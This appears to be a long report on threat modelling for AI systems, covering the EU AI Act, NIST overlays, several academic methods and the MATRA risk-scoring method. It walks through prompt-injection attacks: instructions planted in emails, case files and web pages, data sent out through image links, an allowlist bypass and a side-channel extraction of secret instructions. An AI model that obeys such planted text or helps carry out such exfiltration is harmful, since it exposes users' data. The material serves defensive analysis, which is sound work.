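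*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It doesn't require bad intent; a patient who asks an assistant intended only for booking whether to fast before an operation is misusing it. Article 3 defines the intended purpose by reference to the provider's intention. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a guide by the law firm White & Case, criticises the definition of misuse for not explaining whose intention counts. It is less clear how much human behaviour a provider can reasonably be expected to foresee.

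The European Commission's *Article 9* page says that providers must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also estimate the risks under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, consider other risks that appear in data collected after release, and adopt measures. Read literally, the article requires measures only for the risks of intended use. *Recital 65*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, removes most of the doubt, because it says providers should identify and mitigate risks in light of both the system's purpose and its misuse.

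Other parts of Article 9 match entries in the use-context record. Providers must consider the context in which the system will presumably be used, the knowledge and training they can expect of the deployer (the organisation using the system), and whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. They must also test the system against thresholds set in advance and suited to its intended purpose. The Article covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce. Theft of the clinic's deposits would probably fall outside it because the loss is commercial, so a threat model written only to satisfy Article 9 could omit the refund assistant's main security threat.

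No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives deadlines of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products covered by Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the Annex III fields, which originally had a deadline of August 2026. A tool that screens the clinic's job applicants would probably have the December 2027 deadline. The refund assistant does not obviously fit any of these fields.

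### NIST's use-case overlays

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also organising security guidance by "use case", but it uses the term much more broadly. Its planned overlays adapt an existing catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to different kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five proposed use cases: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and security controls for AI developers.

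Under this division, the drafting aid would count as generative AI and the refund assistant probably as a single agent, so the overlays would reflect that the refund assistant can act. But NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the categories mainly by what the technology does, so the overlays would not distinguish the refund assistant from an agent that can delete medical records.

A January 2026 outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) is more specific. It considers two business uses, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants' résumés. The sample format for a control has fields for the stage of the AI life cycle, the assumptions and the relevant attack, but none for the people affected. The overlays focus mainly on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a clinic worried about rejecting good applicants would need a separate analysis.

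The project is late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, April to June 2026. That outline was still the latest document on the project page when NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026. In the same update, NIST changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, following an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

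### Products without a bounded use

Nobody can list all the tasks that people will bring to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, so the analyst seems to have nowhere to start. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* raises the same problem with the AI Act's concept of intended purpose, which comes from product safety law and fits such assistants badly.

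This objection is strong against the entry for tasks but much weaker against the others. A company that can't predict what people will ask still knows which accounts its assistant can open, whether the assistant can send email or spend money, and which of those actions are reversible. It can forbid some actions whatever the task. It also decides whom to sell the product to and what to promise them. For tasks, the company can write separate records for the most common uses and for some rarer ones where a mistake could do serious harm, such as questions about medicines.

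Harm through advice is the hardest part to cover. Users will ask for help in situations that no record describes, and the company can't judge how much a wrong answer matters without knowing how the user will act on it. If the company assumes the worst plausible use, it makes the product more cautious than most users need. Tests of the model's general accuracy therefore matter more here than for a refund assistant. The clinic avoids much of the problem by limiting its products to a few tasks.

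### Uses that drift after launch

Even a narrow product can acquire new uses without any change to the software. A receptionist who occasionally asks the drafting aid which patient is most urgent may start asking every morning, and its mistakes can then delay treatment. AWS recommends defining in advance which events will trigger a review of the threat model. Its examples are updates to threat intelligence and new features that change data flows or security functions, which would not cover the receptionist's new habit.

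The AI Act has a similar difficulty. It defines a substantial modification as a change to the system that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If staff use an unchanged drafting aid to decide who is most urgent, that use might not meet the definition. For a high-risk system, the provider is more likely to discover the new use through the monitoring data it must collect after release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 amendments also revised the requirements for this monitoring.

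The clinic can look for drift by reading a random sample of requests and comparing them with its record. If one request in a hundred asks who is most urgent, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Privacy rules may limit who can read the sample, and an automatic filter would mostly find new uses that somebody had already thought of. When the clinic finds a new use, it can block it or add it to the intended tasks and reopen the threat model.

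## How threats are found, and how much the methods miss

After recording the use context and drawing a diagram of the system, a team still has to find the threats. *ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) divides threat modelling into modelling, which produces a picture of the system, and enumeration, which searches that picture for threats, usually using a classified list of attacks. Researchers who adapt threat modelling to AI change the picture, the list or both.

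Software can list some of the threats. Threat Dragon is a free drawing tool from OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security. According to *ThreatForest* (2026), it suggests stock STRIDE threats based on each element's type and on which data flows cross a trust boundary. If the clinic's analyst draws an arrow from an outside mailbox to the assistant, a tool of this kind can suggest tampering, as it would for an arrow into an ordinary web server. The analyst has to recognise that an email can also contain instructions that a language model might follow. She then has to discard any suggested threats that could not happen at this clinic.

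### Catalogues and methods

A method sets out what an analyst should draw, which parts to examine and in what order. A catalogue lists attacks that people have seen or demonstrated. MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a much shorter catalogue. Neither shows the clinic which entries matter for a refund assistant. MAESTRO is a method with a small catalogue attached to each of its layers.

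Threat catalogues can be very large. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, as well as 25 categories of harmful content. An organisation still needs a method for choosing among them that considers its business priorities, its industry and the design of its system.

Anyone who relies on one catalogue will also miss the threats it leaves out. Cisco's researchers compared several catalogues on seven dimensions and judged that neither ATLAS nor the OWASP lists covered harmful content. They gave Cisco's own catalogue full marks on all seven, which is to be expected because they chose the dimensions.

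### STRIDE extended with AI assets

STRIDE-AI adds a step between the diagram and the six STRIDE categories. Its designers, Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, have the analyst list the assets that a machine learning system uses or produces over its life, in six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts such as the design of the model. The analyst then works through each asset:

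1. State what the asset is supposed to do, and what it must not do.
2. Ask how it could fail, how someone could misuse it, and what the end user would experience. These questions come from failure mode and effects analysis, an established engineering technique.
3. Match each failure to the security property it violates, and the property to its STRIDE threat.
4. Work out with the developers the conditions under which the threat could materialise.

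Labelled training data, for example, fails if someone changes enough of the labels. That violates integrity, so the threat is tampering.

Mauri and Damiani had to redefine the security properties to fit machine learning. Their definition of confidentiality for training data compares two models. *F* learns from the real training set, and *F′* learns from a copy in which a random record replaces one real record, *e*. The training set is confidential if, whichever record is replaced, observing *F* reveals no more about *e* than observing *F′* does. If the clinic fine-tuned a model on patients' letters and the model repeated one of them, the training set would fail this test.

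Their definition of availability is looser. A model is available if it computes "useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise". A fluent but wrong answer about eating before an operation is distinguishable from noise but not useful, so analysts could disagree about whether it counts as a threat.

The worked example is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Measuring devices at each site sign their readings and send them to the energy company, which adds labels and passes the data to a separate platform for training. Mauri and Damiani drew a tree of the ways to tamper with this data. The signatures allowed them to remove the branch for inserting false readings, but they had to keep the branch for changing labels because the company adds those after the devices sign. They then scored three threats with DREAD, which they acknowledge is subjective, and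 got 4.0, 4.4 and 5.2 out of 10. All three counted as medium risk, so the ratings give little help in deciding what to fix first.

A separate framework with the same name, *STRIDE-AI* (2026), reinterprets the STRIDE categories. For example, it treats jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) as elevation of privilege.

*Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), by security researchers at Ericsson, uses a simpler scheme for future 6G networks that would offer AI to customers as a service. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the analyst draws a data flow diagram, sorts the assets into data, model, environment and process, and consults a list of STRIDE threats and mitigations for each group. This is quicker than asking how every asset could fail, but the analyst will find few threats that are not on the lists.

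### ADMIn's three attack surfaces

Kumar and colleagues argue that starting from assets suits the developers of AI software better than the organisations that buy it. ADMIn (Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input) starts from attacks instead. Its diagram shows how a team makes the software, in ten processes over three phases:

- Data processing covers setting requirements, preparing the data, and choosing and labelling its features.
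- Model development covers training, evaluation during development, tuning, and a final evaluation.
- Deployment covers installing the software, making decisions with its outputs, and monitoring the model.

The analyst deletes the processes that don't apply and checks the rest against nine types of attack. Two target data (stealing it or poisoning it), and three target the model (altering it, copying it, or learning the rules it enforces). The other four target inputs: prompt injection, denial of service, evasion of a classifier, and interception of data on its way in or out.

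The clinic buys its model, so it would delete most of the first two phases and be left mainly with attacks on inputs. Those are sensible for it to examine, but somebody else still trained the model, and a diagram that omits the training won't prompt the clinic to ask how they did it. ADMIn also lists only attacks, so it leaves out the wrong advice about fasting, which involves no attacker.

### ThreatFinderAI's diagrams and knowledge bases

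ThreatFinderAI automates the link between the picture and the list. Its makers, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, added 72 AI-related symbols to a common diagram editor. Each symbol carries a hidden label that gives its type of asset. The tool matches these labels with threats from three sources: ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange, and a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The procedure has seven steps:

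1. Choose the most important asset and the security property it needs.
2. Draw the system.
3. Let the tool extract the assets from the drawing.
4. Let it look up the threats to each asset.
5. Decide which threats are relevant.
6. Look up countermeasures.
7. If necessary, estimate the financial losses that remain possible.

The researchers tried this on a law firm's plan to have a language model draft objection letters. The firm chose customer data as its main asset and confidentiality as the property to protect. The tool found ten assets, four of which concerned confidentiality. It suggested six threats to the customer data. The analysts removed those that arise only during model development, which left three: leaks through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the customer database.

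The first step had a large effect on this result. The firm gave less weight to the accuracy of the letters because an adviser would check each one, so the analysts didn't consider what would happen if the adviser stopped checking carefully. They also set aside the case files, which came from an outside service, because they contained none of the firm's secrets. But a case file is an obvious place to plant instructions for the model, and none of the three remaining threats covers this.

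For the seventh step, the analysts estimated that the firm would lose customers between zero and five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. After 100,000 simulations, the tool gave a median loss of 1.8 million francs. That is nearly four times the largest estimate for a single loss, which looks high for a median, and the researchers don't explain it. They say nobody can verify such estimates because data on AI risks is lacking.

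### The model as a possible threat actor

An older idea requires no catalogue. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published on the website of the security company NCC Group, recommended treating a language model as a potential threat actor, meaning anyone who might attack the system. Designers should then deny the model everything they would deny an attacker.

An analyst can search for threats by listing everything the assistant can reach and the user cannot, then writing a threat for each item. For example, a patient may see only her own appointments while the clinic's assistant can read everyone's, so other patients' appointments are a potential target. Hiding the model's replies may not prevent leaks. In nccdavid's example, an application shows only whether a model rates a joke as funny. An attacker submits a "joke" that instructs the model to answer "funny" if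 its secret instructions begin with a letter from A to M. About five such questions identify one letter, and the attacker can automate thousands of them.

Taken literally, the rule would forbid the refund assistant, which exists to do something that patients cannot do themselves. The clinic could keep the assistant by having ordinary code decide the amount and the card, so that the model can only ask for a refund. The rule dates from February 2024, the year before Huang proposed MAESTRO, and nccdavid applied it to language models "in their current state". But the reason for it remains, because models still have the bias towards following instructions that Microsoft described.

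### A field study of three methods

In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues reported how three of these methods performed on a real product. They had searched the academic literature in June 2025 for methods that start from a system's architecture and cover threats relevant to generative AI. They found 337 papers, kept 137 after screening titles and abstracts, and kept eight after reading the full texts. They accepted only papers from established academic venues, which excluded methods published on industry blogs, such as MAESTRO.

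The researchers selected ThreatFinderAI, ADMIn and Ericsson's framework from the final eight papers. Two of the eight were on STRIDE-AI, but the researchers classed it as a method for older machine learning systems and did not test it. They wanted methods already validated in a case study, but relaxed this requirement to admit a third. They name ADMIn as the exception in their text, but their table lists a case study for ADMIn and only a proof of concept for Ericsson's framework.

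The product belongs to a small company and reads customers' emails and PDF attachments to produce market reports for them. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Microsoft's original pairings would generate 166 STRIDE questions for a diagram this size, compared with 31 for the clinic's website. The researchers concentrated on the parts that use a language model. They count three such processes when they describe the system, but analyse four: PDF processing, email processing, preparation of customer records, and report generation.

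The researchers applied each method themselves and compared the threats they found with the OWASP Top 10. The table shows where each method found a threat in each category.

| OWASP category | Ericsson's framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | All 4 processes | All 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | All 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | All 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
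| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | All 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | All 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming and 3 outgoing flows |
| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
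| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | PDF processing, report generation | PDF processing, report generation | PDF processing, report generation |

Of the nine applicable categories, Ericsson's framework covered three, and ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same four. All three methods missed the other five.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including how much effort the method would take and how well it identified threats specific to generative AI. ADMIn scored below the other two on finding important threats and on suggesting clear remedies, possibly because the company doesn't build its own models, so the list of attacks on models was of little use to it. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people.

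These ratings are first impressions, because the developers had read a report on the methods but had not applied any of them. Their scores for effort were therefore guesses. The report also gave the number of OWASP categories each method covered, which may have influenced their answers. Their comments are more informative. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and admitted that the team would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. Others asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to the system they use to track their work.

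### Why all three methods missed the same threats

**Supply chain.** This category covers flaws in components from other companies, such as a pretrained model or a software library. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that none of the three methods had symbols or threat lists for such components. A data flow diagram shows data moving through a running system, so a previously installed library doesn't appear in it. The way the researchers applied the methods may also have contributed to the gap. ThreatFinderAI's makers tell users to draw the collection of training data even when a supplier does it out of sight, but in the field study the researchers redrew the company's existing diagram in the tool's notation. An analyst at the clinic could add each supplier to the diagram as an external entity, with an arrow for whatever it delivers.

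A product has **excessive agency** when it can do more than its task requires. Arrows in a diagram don't show this because they don't show permissions. The arrow from the refund assistant to the payment system looks the same whether the limit is one deposit or the clinic's whole balance, and whether or not a receptionist approves each payment. ADMIn's list of attacks has no entry for excessive agency. Comparing the model's access with the attacker's, as nccdavid suggested, would reveal the problem, and so would the actions entry in a use-context record.

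**Misinformation** is false output that somebody relies on, so an analyst needs the use context to find it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to show where flawed output may travel and who is responsible for validating it. STRIDE-AI's question about what the end user would experience comes closer to covering this than anything in ADMIn's list, but nobody knows whether it would have helped here.

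The remaining gaps have similar causes. Improper output handling, for example, happens in the software that receives a model's output, but the researchers analysed only the model-assisted processes and the data flowing directly into and out of them.

### What one case and one checklist can show

The field study is weak evidence about which method is best. A method gets credit for a category if it finds one threat there, even if it misses many others, and gets no credit for a real threat outside the Top 10. Model extraction, for example, is on both Ericsson's and ADMIn's lists but has no category of its own in the Top 10. The comparison may also favour ThreatFinderAI, because one of its knowledge bases comes from OWASP. The researchers also did not report how many irrelevant threats each method produced, although these take up a team's time.

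Some of the results depend on how the researchers matched threats to categories, because they left out unclear matches. Ericsson's framework scored nothing for prompt injection, although its list includes evasion attacks, which the researchers describe as manipulating outside inputs to change a model's behaviour or bypass its intended logic. A more generous reader could count these attacks as prompt injection, and the framework would then cover the same four categories as its rivals.

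The choice of product also affected the results. ADMIn would have been more useful to a company that trained its own model. The product only writes reports, so it has much less power to misuse than an agent that moves money, and the methods had few opportunities to find excessive agency in its diagram.

The gaps the methods share are better evidence than their ranking, because the cause of those gaps doesn't depend on this company. A method with no symbol for a supplier and no list of supply-chain threats won't lead an analyst to those threats at a bank or a hospital either, though an experienced analyst may think of them unaided. The study therefore gives a good reason to supplement these methods, but almost none to choose one over another.

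### How accurate STRIDE was before AI

Conventional threat modelling also misses threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), in which Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen found STRIDE relatively time-consuming and prone to false negatives (threats the analysts overlooked). Some of what the newer methods miss may therefore be due to the general difficulty of the task.

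More careful diagrams may not be enough. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, which found that written descriptions of the system and the threats were sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams for judging whether an analysis was complete. A clinic that keeps only the diagram could lose information a reviewer needs to spot gaps in the analysis.

### Tests against experts, and automated tools

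To measure missed threats, researchers need to know which threats exist. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) notes that researchers have typically used a reference model written by an expert for this.

In a test of the ThreatFinderAI tool by its makers, four specialists in security, AI and data science modelled a healthcare data platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people with no stated knowledge of cybersecurity then analysed the same platform with the tool, and the specialists compared the results with their own. Four of the seven, including a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the assets, found all the relevant threats. The other three, a lawyer and two people with software or information systems degrees, missed some.

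This result is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds, because the tool's knowledge base held 96 threats, including all 44 on the specialists' list. Participants had to recognise threats the tool could show them, which is easier than thinking of them, and someone who accepted every suggestion would have missed nothing. The researchers acknowledge that users still had to discard less relevant threats but don't report how many wrong ones users kept. No comparison group worked without the tool, and the specialists who marked the answers had also written the answer key.

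The other methods have been tried in different ways. Mauri and Damiani worked through the solar example themselves, Kumar and colleagues applied ADMIn to two real products, and the field study used a checklist.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) automates much more of the work. It adds a seventh category to STRIDE, *A*, for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. Three models each examine a picture of the system and list the threats to it. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, then combines the lists into one threat model.

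Bandara and colleagues claim that this significantly improves accuracy, but their evidence cannot support the claim. They trained the image models on about 1,200 diagrams that software had generated and labelled. They set aside a sixth of these for testing but report no test score. Instead, they report how the models' error fell during training and show a few examples. In one, a model found only prompt injection before the extra training, and afterwards also found poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. The error was up to three times as high on diagrams outside the training set as on those within it, which the researchers recognise as a sign of overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to do as well on new ones). They say the results agree better with expert annotations, but give no figure for missed threats or false alarms and no comparison with an expert's threat model.

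Using a language model to find threats has had mixed results elsewhere. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on a narrower task, sorting threats against 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, or by enough to make threat modelling reliable. Sorting a threat that someone has already described should be easier than finding one in a diagram, so the clinic should treat a language model's list of threats as suggestions to check.

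Researchers could also test a method on applications with known vulnerabilities and count how many of them analysts find with it. The list of correct answers would then no longer depend on one expert's judgement. But it would still contain only known flaws, which are unlikely to include a receptionist trusting a fluent letter too much.

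## Tracing harms to attack paths and ranking them

To decide which threat a team should deal with first, an analyst has to connect each one to a harm and judge how easily that harm could come about. A list of threats isn't enough, because "prompt injection" on the clinic's list could mean a rude reply or the theft of every patient's records.

MATRA, a threat modelling method for AI agents published in May 2026, starts from the harms. The analyst describes the system and writes a set of impact scenarios, each naming a harm to a particular asset, such as the theft of customers' booking records. For each scenario, the analyst draws an attack tree, which breaks the harm down into the objectives, techniques and concrete routes that would cause it. The analyst then calculates a risk score.

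An attack tree puts a harm at the top and the ways to cause it on the branches below. The security writer Bruce Schneier described the method in 1999. An attacker needs only one of several alternative branches, but needs all the branches under an AND. The University of Toronto's *Sample attack tree* (2025) has the theft of a research dataset at the top. A thief could phish for someone's password, exploit a software flaw, or find files that were left open to the public. One route through the software branch has an AND, because the thief must both notice that a WordPress plugin is out of date and exploit a known flaw in it. Each branch needs its own remedy: staff training for phishing, patching for software flaws, and regular permission reviews for open files.

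### The booking platform

The MATRA paper demonstrates the method on an invented but realistic business. A developer working alone runs an online booking platform with help from OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a personal computer. She instructs it through the messaging service Telegram. It also reads and answers customers' support emails, runs commands, browses the web and queries the live database of customers, bookings and invoices. OpenClaw can run commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to anything outside it, but this is off by default.

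For the system analysis, the designers draw a data flow diagram and list seven assets: credentials, messaging accounts, the developer's files, the agent's conversation history and memory, the agent application itself, the database, and the platform's customers. Customers are on the list because the agent can write to them in the developer's name, and an attacker could use this to trick them into revealing passwords. The diagram also shows that the sandbox covers only commands and file operations, so the tools for sending messages and browsing run outside it.

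The impact assessment rates how badly the business would suffer if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, with separate ratings for attacks and accidents where the cause matters. It produces nine impact scenarios and rates them all High except the poisoning of the agent's long-term memory, which it rates Moderate.

The designers then use a list from NIST to choose who or what could cause these harms. They select a malicious customer with low capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider whose capability is between the two, and accidents. They recommend always including accidents when an agent uses tools by itself, because a model can do damage without any attacker.

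Each of their trees has two objectives, both of which must be met. To steal data, an attacker has to manipulate the model and get the data out. To corrupt data, they have to manipulate the model and make it carry out an unauthorised action. In the trees for accidents, an unexpected output from the model replaces manipulation. The level below the objectives lists techniques, such as indirect prompt injection, and the level below that lists routes specific to this system, such as an instruction in a support email.

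### From routes to a score

The analyst rates the skill that each route requires and looks up how well the attacker's capability fits it.

| Attacker's capability | Route needs Low skill | Route needs Moderate skill | Route needs High skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High fit | Moderate fit | Low fit |
| Moderate | High fit | High fit | Moderate fit |
| High | High fit | High fit | High fit |

She then judges how likely the route is to work with the existing controls in place. MATRA calls this the residual success likelihood. A second table combines it with the capability fit to give the route's likelihood.

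| Capability fit | Residual success Low | Residual success Moderate | Residual success High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Accidents need no skill, so the analyst rates how likely the mistake itself is. The route's likelihood can't exceed that rating, however weak the controls are.

To get from routes to the whole scenario, the analyst takes the highest likelihood within each objective, because an attacker can choose the easiest route. She then takes the lowest of those values across the objectives, because all of them must succeed. If *ℓ(r)* is the likelihood of route *r*, the likelihood of the scenario is

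*L* = min over objectives ( max over routes *r* in that objective of *ℓ(r)* ).

A final table combines the likelihood with the impact.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 (Moderate) | 6 (High) | 9 (Very High) |
| Moderate | 2 (Low) | 4 (Moderate) | 6 (High) |
| Low | 1 (Very Low) | 2 (Low) | 3 (Moderate) |

### Customer data stolen through a support email

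Suppose a customer emails the platform's support address with an instruction to look up other customers' records and send them to him. The agent reads the email, queries the database and sends the results. The impact is High. Manipulating the model is also rated High, because anyone can email the support address and the designers know of no control that reliably stops the injection. Getting the data out is rated High too, since the agent can send email. The lower of these last two ratings is High, so the risk is 9.

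Turning on the sandbox blocks one route for sending the data out, a command that uploads it to a website. But the agent can still email the data, because the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox. It can also put the data in the web address of an image in a Telegram message. Telegram fetches such images automatically, which sends the data to whoever controls the address. The easiest remaining route is still rated High, so the risk is still 9. The risk falls to 3 only when the developer restricts the recipients and links in the agent's outgoing messages, which reduces the second objective to Low.

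This is the most useful result in the demonstration, because the tree shows which routes to the theft remain after the sandbox is turned on. Without it, a developer who followed the sensible general advice to turn on the sandbox might think she had dealt with the theft.

The fall to 3 depends on how much skill the analyst decides is needed to get the data out. The next table applies MATRA's lookup tables to a malicious customer with low capability. It assumes that the restrictions reduce residual success from High to Low, but that residual success for manipulating the model stays High.

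| Skill needed by the easiest way out | Capability fit | Risk by default | Risk with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 9 | 6 |
| Moderate | Moderate | 9 | 3 |
| High | Low | 6 | 3 |

Only a Moderate skill rating gives both published scores. An analyst who thinks "send me the list" takes little skill would get 6 after the restrictions. If the attacker is a competitor with moderate capability, the scores are 9 and then 3 only if every way out needs High skill. In the bottom row of the combination table, a High fit and a Low chance of residual success still give Moderate, so an easy attack can never fall to Low, even if a control blocks it completely.

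This caution is partly justified, because controls on outgoing traffic can fail. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that by default could contact only websites on an approved list. The list included Anthropic's own service, so researchers got the agent to upload files there, using an account the attacker controlled. The booking platform's problem is simpler, because its agent exists partly to answer customers and a list of approved recipients would probably include the malicious one. Unless the developer also checks what the replies contain, a Low rating for this customer looks optimistic.

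### A mistaken update with no attacker

In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the payment condition, so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue figures are wrong.

The designers rate the likelihood of such a mistake Moderate. They rate the chance that the mistaken command takes effect High, because the agent has unrestricted write access and nobody confirms its commands. The lower of these two ratings is Moderate, which combined with High impact gives a risk of 6. If the agent's database account can only read data, the chance of the command taking effect falls to Low and the risk falls to 3.

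However, the impact assessment rates accidental damage to the database's integrity as Moderate. The designers seem to have calculated these scores with the High rating for deliberate damage. With the Moderate rating, read-only access would still lower the risk, from 4 to 2, but the default risk would count as Moderate instead of High.

Read-only access also stops the agent from doing what the developer wanted, which was to cancel the unpaid bookings. MATRA's score includes the reduced risk but not the lost function. The designers mention an alternative that keeps the function, in which the agent prepares each change and a person confirms it before it becomes permanent.

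A third scenario concerns availability. A competitor puts an instruction on a web page that the agent reads, and the agent follows it by running a query that matches every booking with every other booking. The query takes up so much of the database's capacity that the booking platform stops working.

| Scenario | Controls | Model obeys an attacker or makes a mistake | Harmful step succeeds | Likelihood | Risk |
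|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Default | High | High | High | 9 |
| Data theft | Sandbox | High | High | High | 9 |
| Data theft | Recipients and links restricted | High | Low | Low | 3 |
| Mistaken update | Default | Moderate | High | Moderate | 6 |
| Mistaken update | Read-only access | Moderate | Low | Low | 3 |
| Outage | Default | High | High | High | 9 |
| Outage | Limits on queries | High | Low | Low | 3 |

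The outage score of 3 also depends on how much skill the attack is assumed to need. For a competitor with moderate capability, the score from the tables is 3 only if every harmful query needs High skill; otherwise it is 6. The query is one line long, although the attacker might need some knowledge of the database to write it.

Every improvement in the table comes from limiting what happens after the model obeys an attacker or makes a mistake, because none of the controls makes either less likely. This fits the usual advice to assume that some injections will succeed. But the designers keep manipulation at High whatever the developer does, so their scores would not reflect a switch to a model that is much harder to manipulate.

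### Should likelihood affect priority?

Each score in MATRA's final table is likelihood times impact, if Low, Moderate and High stand for 1, 2 and 3. For systems used on a massive scale, Microsoft rejects this way of setting priorities. It wants impact to determine the priority and likelihood to determine the kind of response. People can review and escalate rare but severe failures, while frequent failures need automated controls. Every threat needs a response plan, however unlikely it is.

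The clinic can test both rules on two harms. The theft of all its patients' records has Low likelihood and High impact. An assistant that gets the opening hours wrong several times a day has High likelihood and Low impact. MATRA scores both at 3. An occasional double booking that disrupts a doctor's morning might be Moderate on both scales and score 4. If the clinic worked down the list, it would fix the double bookings before doing anything about the possible theft.

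Under Microsoft's rule, the theft comes first. The clinic might require a person to approve any request for more than a few records at once. It might have software insert the correct opening hours into replies, because nobody can check every reply. This seems better than treating the two problems as equal.

The two harms could still tie if the clinic used exact figures instead of three levels. Suppose the theft has a one in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost £2 million, while the wrong opening hours waste £40 of staff time on each of 250 working days. Both have an expected cost of £10,000 a year. The clinic can absorb the cost of the wrong opening hours indefinitely, but the theft might force it to close, so the clinic has good reason to deal with the theft first.

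Adding a third factor doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) scores threats to a network-monitoring agent by multiplying probability, impact and exploitability, each rated from 1 to 3. If both of the clinic's problems are easy to trigger, the theft scores 1 × 3 × 3 and the wrong hours score 3 × 1 × 3, so both score 9.

But Microsoft's rule gives too little guidance when most impacts are high. The developer of the booking platform has eight scenarios with High impact and can't work on all of them at once. She should address a route that any customer could use before one she has already restricted, and the two differ only in likelihood. Microsoft explains how likelihood should affect the response to a threat, but not how to choose between two severe threats when there is time to fix only one.

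A team can get most of the benefit of both rules by sorting its scenarios by impact first and then by likelihood. It should also report the two ratings separately, because a manager learns much more from "Low likelihood, High impact" than from a single score of 3.

### How rare failures become common

Microsoft's main argument against multiplication is that rare failures become common in a large enough deployment. If a failure has probability *p* in each interaction and there are *n* independent interactions, the expected number of failures is *np*. The chance of at least one is

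1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to 1 − e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small.

For a failure that happens once in a million interactions, the results are as follows.

| Interactions a day | Expected failures a day | Chance of at least one in a day | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 37 |
| 10 million | 10 | More than 99.99% | 3,650 |
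| 2 billion | 2,000 | Practically 100% | 730,000 |

This arithmetic is a good argument against multiplying impact by the probability of failure in a single interaction, but a weaker one against multiplication itself. Suppose each failure costs £50,000. Multiplying that by the expected number of failures a year gives about £1,800 for the clinic, with its 100 interactions a day, and more than £180 million for a company with 10 million a day. The second figure would not falsely reassure anyone, so the mistake Microsoft describes comes from leaving out the number of interactions.

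MATRA's tables also omit how many emails the agent reads and how many database changes it makes, although they cover the attacker's skill and the strength of the controls. A mistaken update would therefore get the same likelihood rating for the lone developer as for a company running ten thousand copies of the agent. A team could correct this by defining the levels as frequencies, for example by defining High as more than once a year across all its customers.

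A harder problem with multiplying probability by impact is that the probability of a rare failure is usually a guess. A few thousand tests can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in 100,000, but the expected harm is ten times as high at the second rate. When the possible harm is severe and the estimate is this uncertain, Microsoft's advice to put impact first makes sense for a small deployment too.

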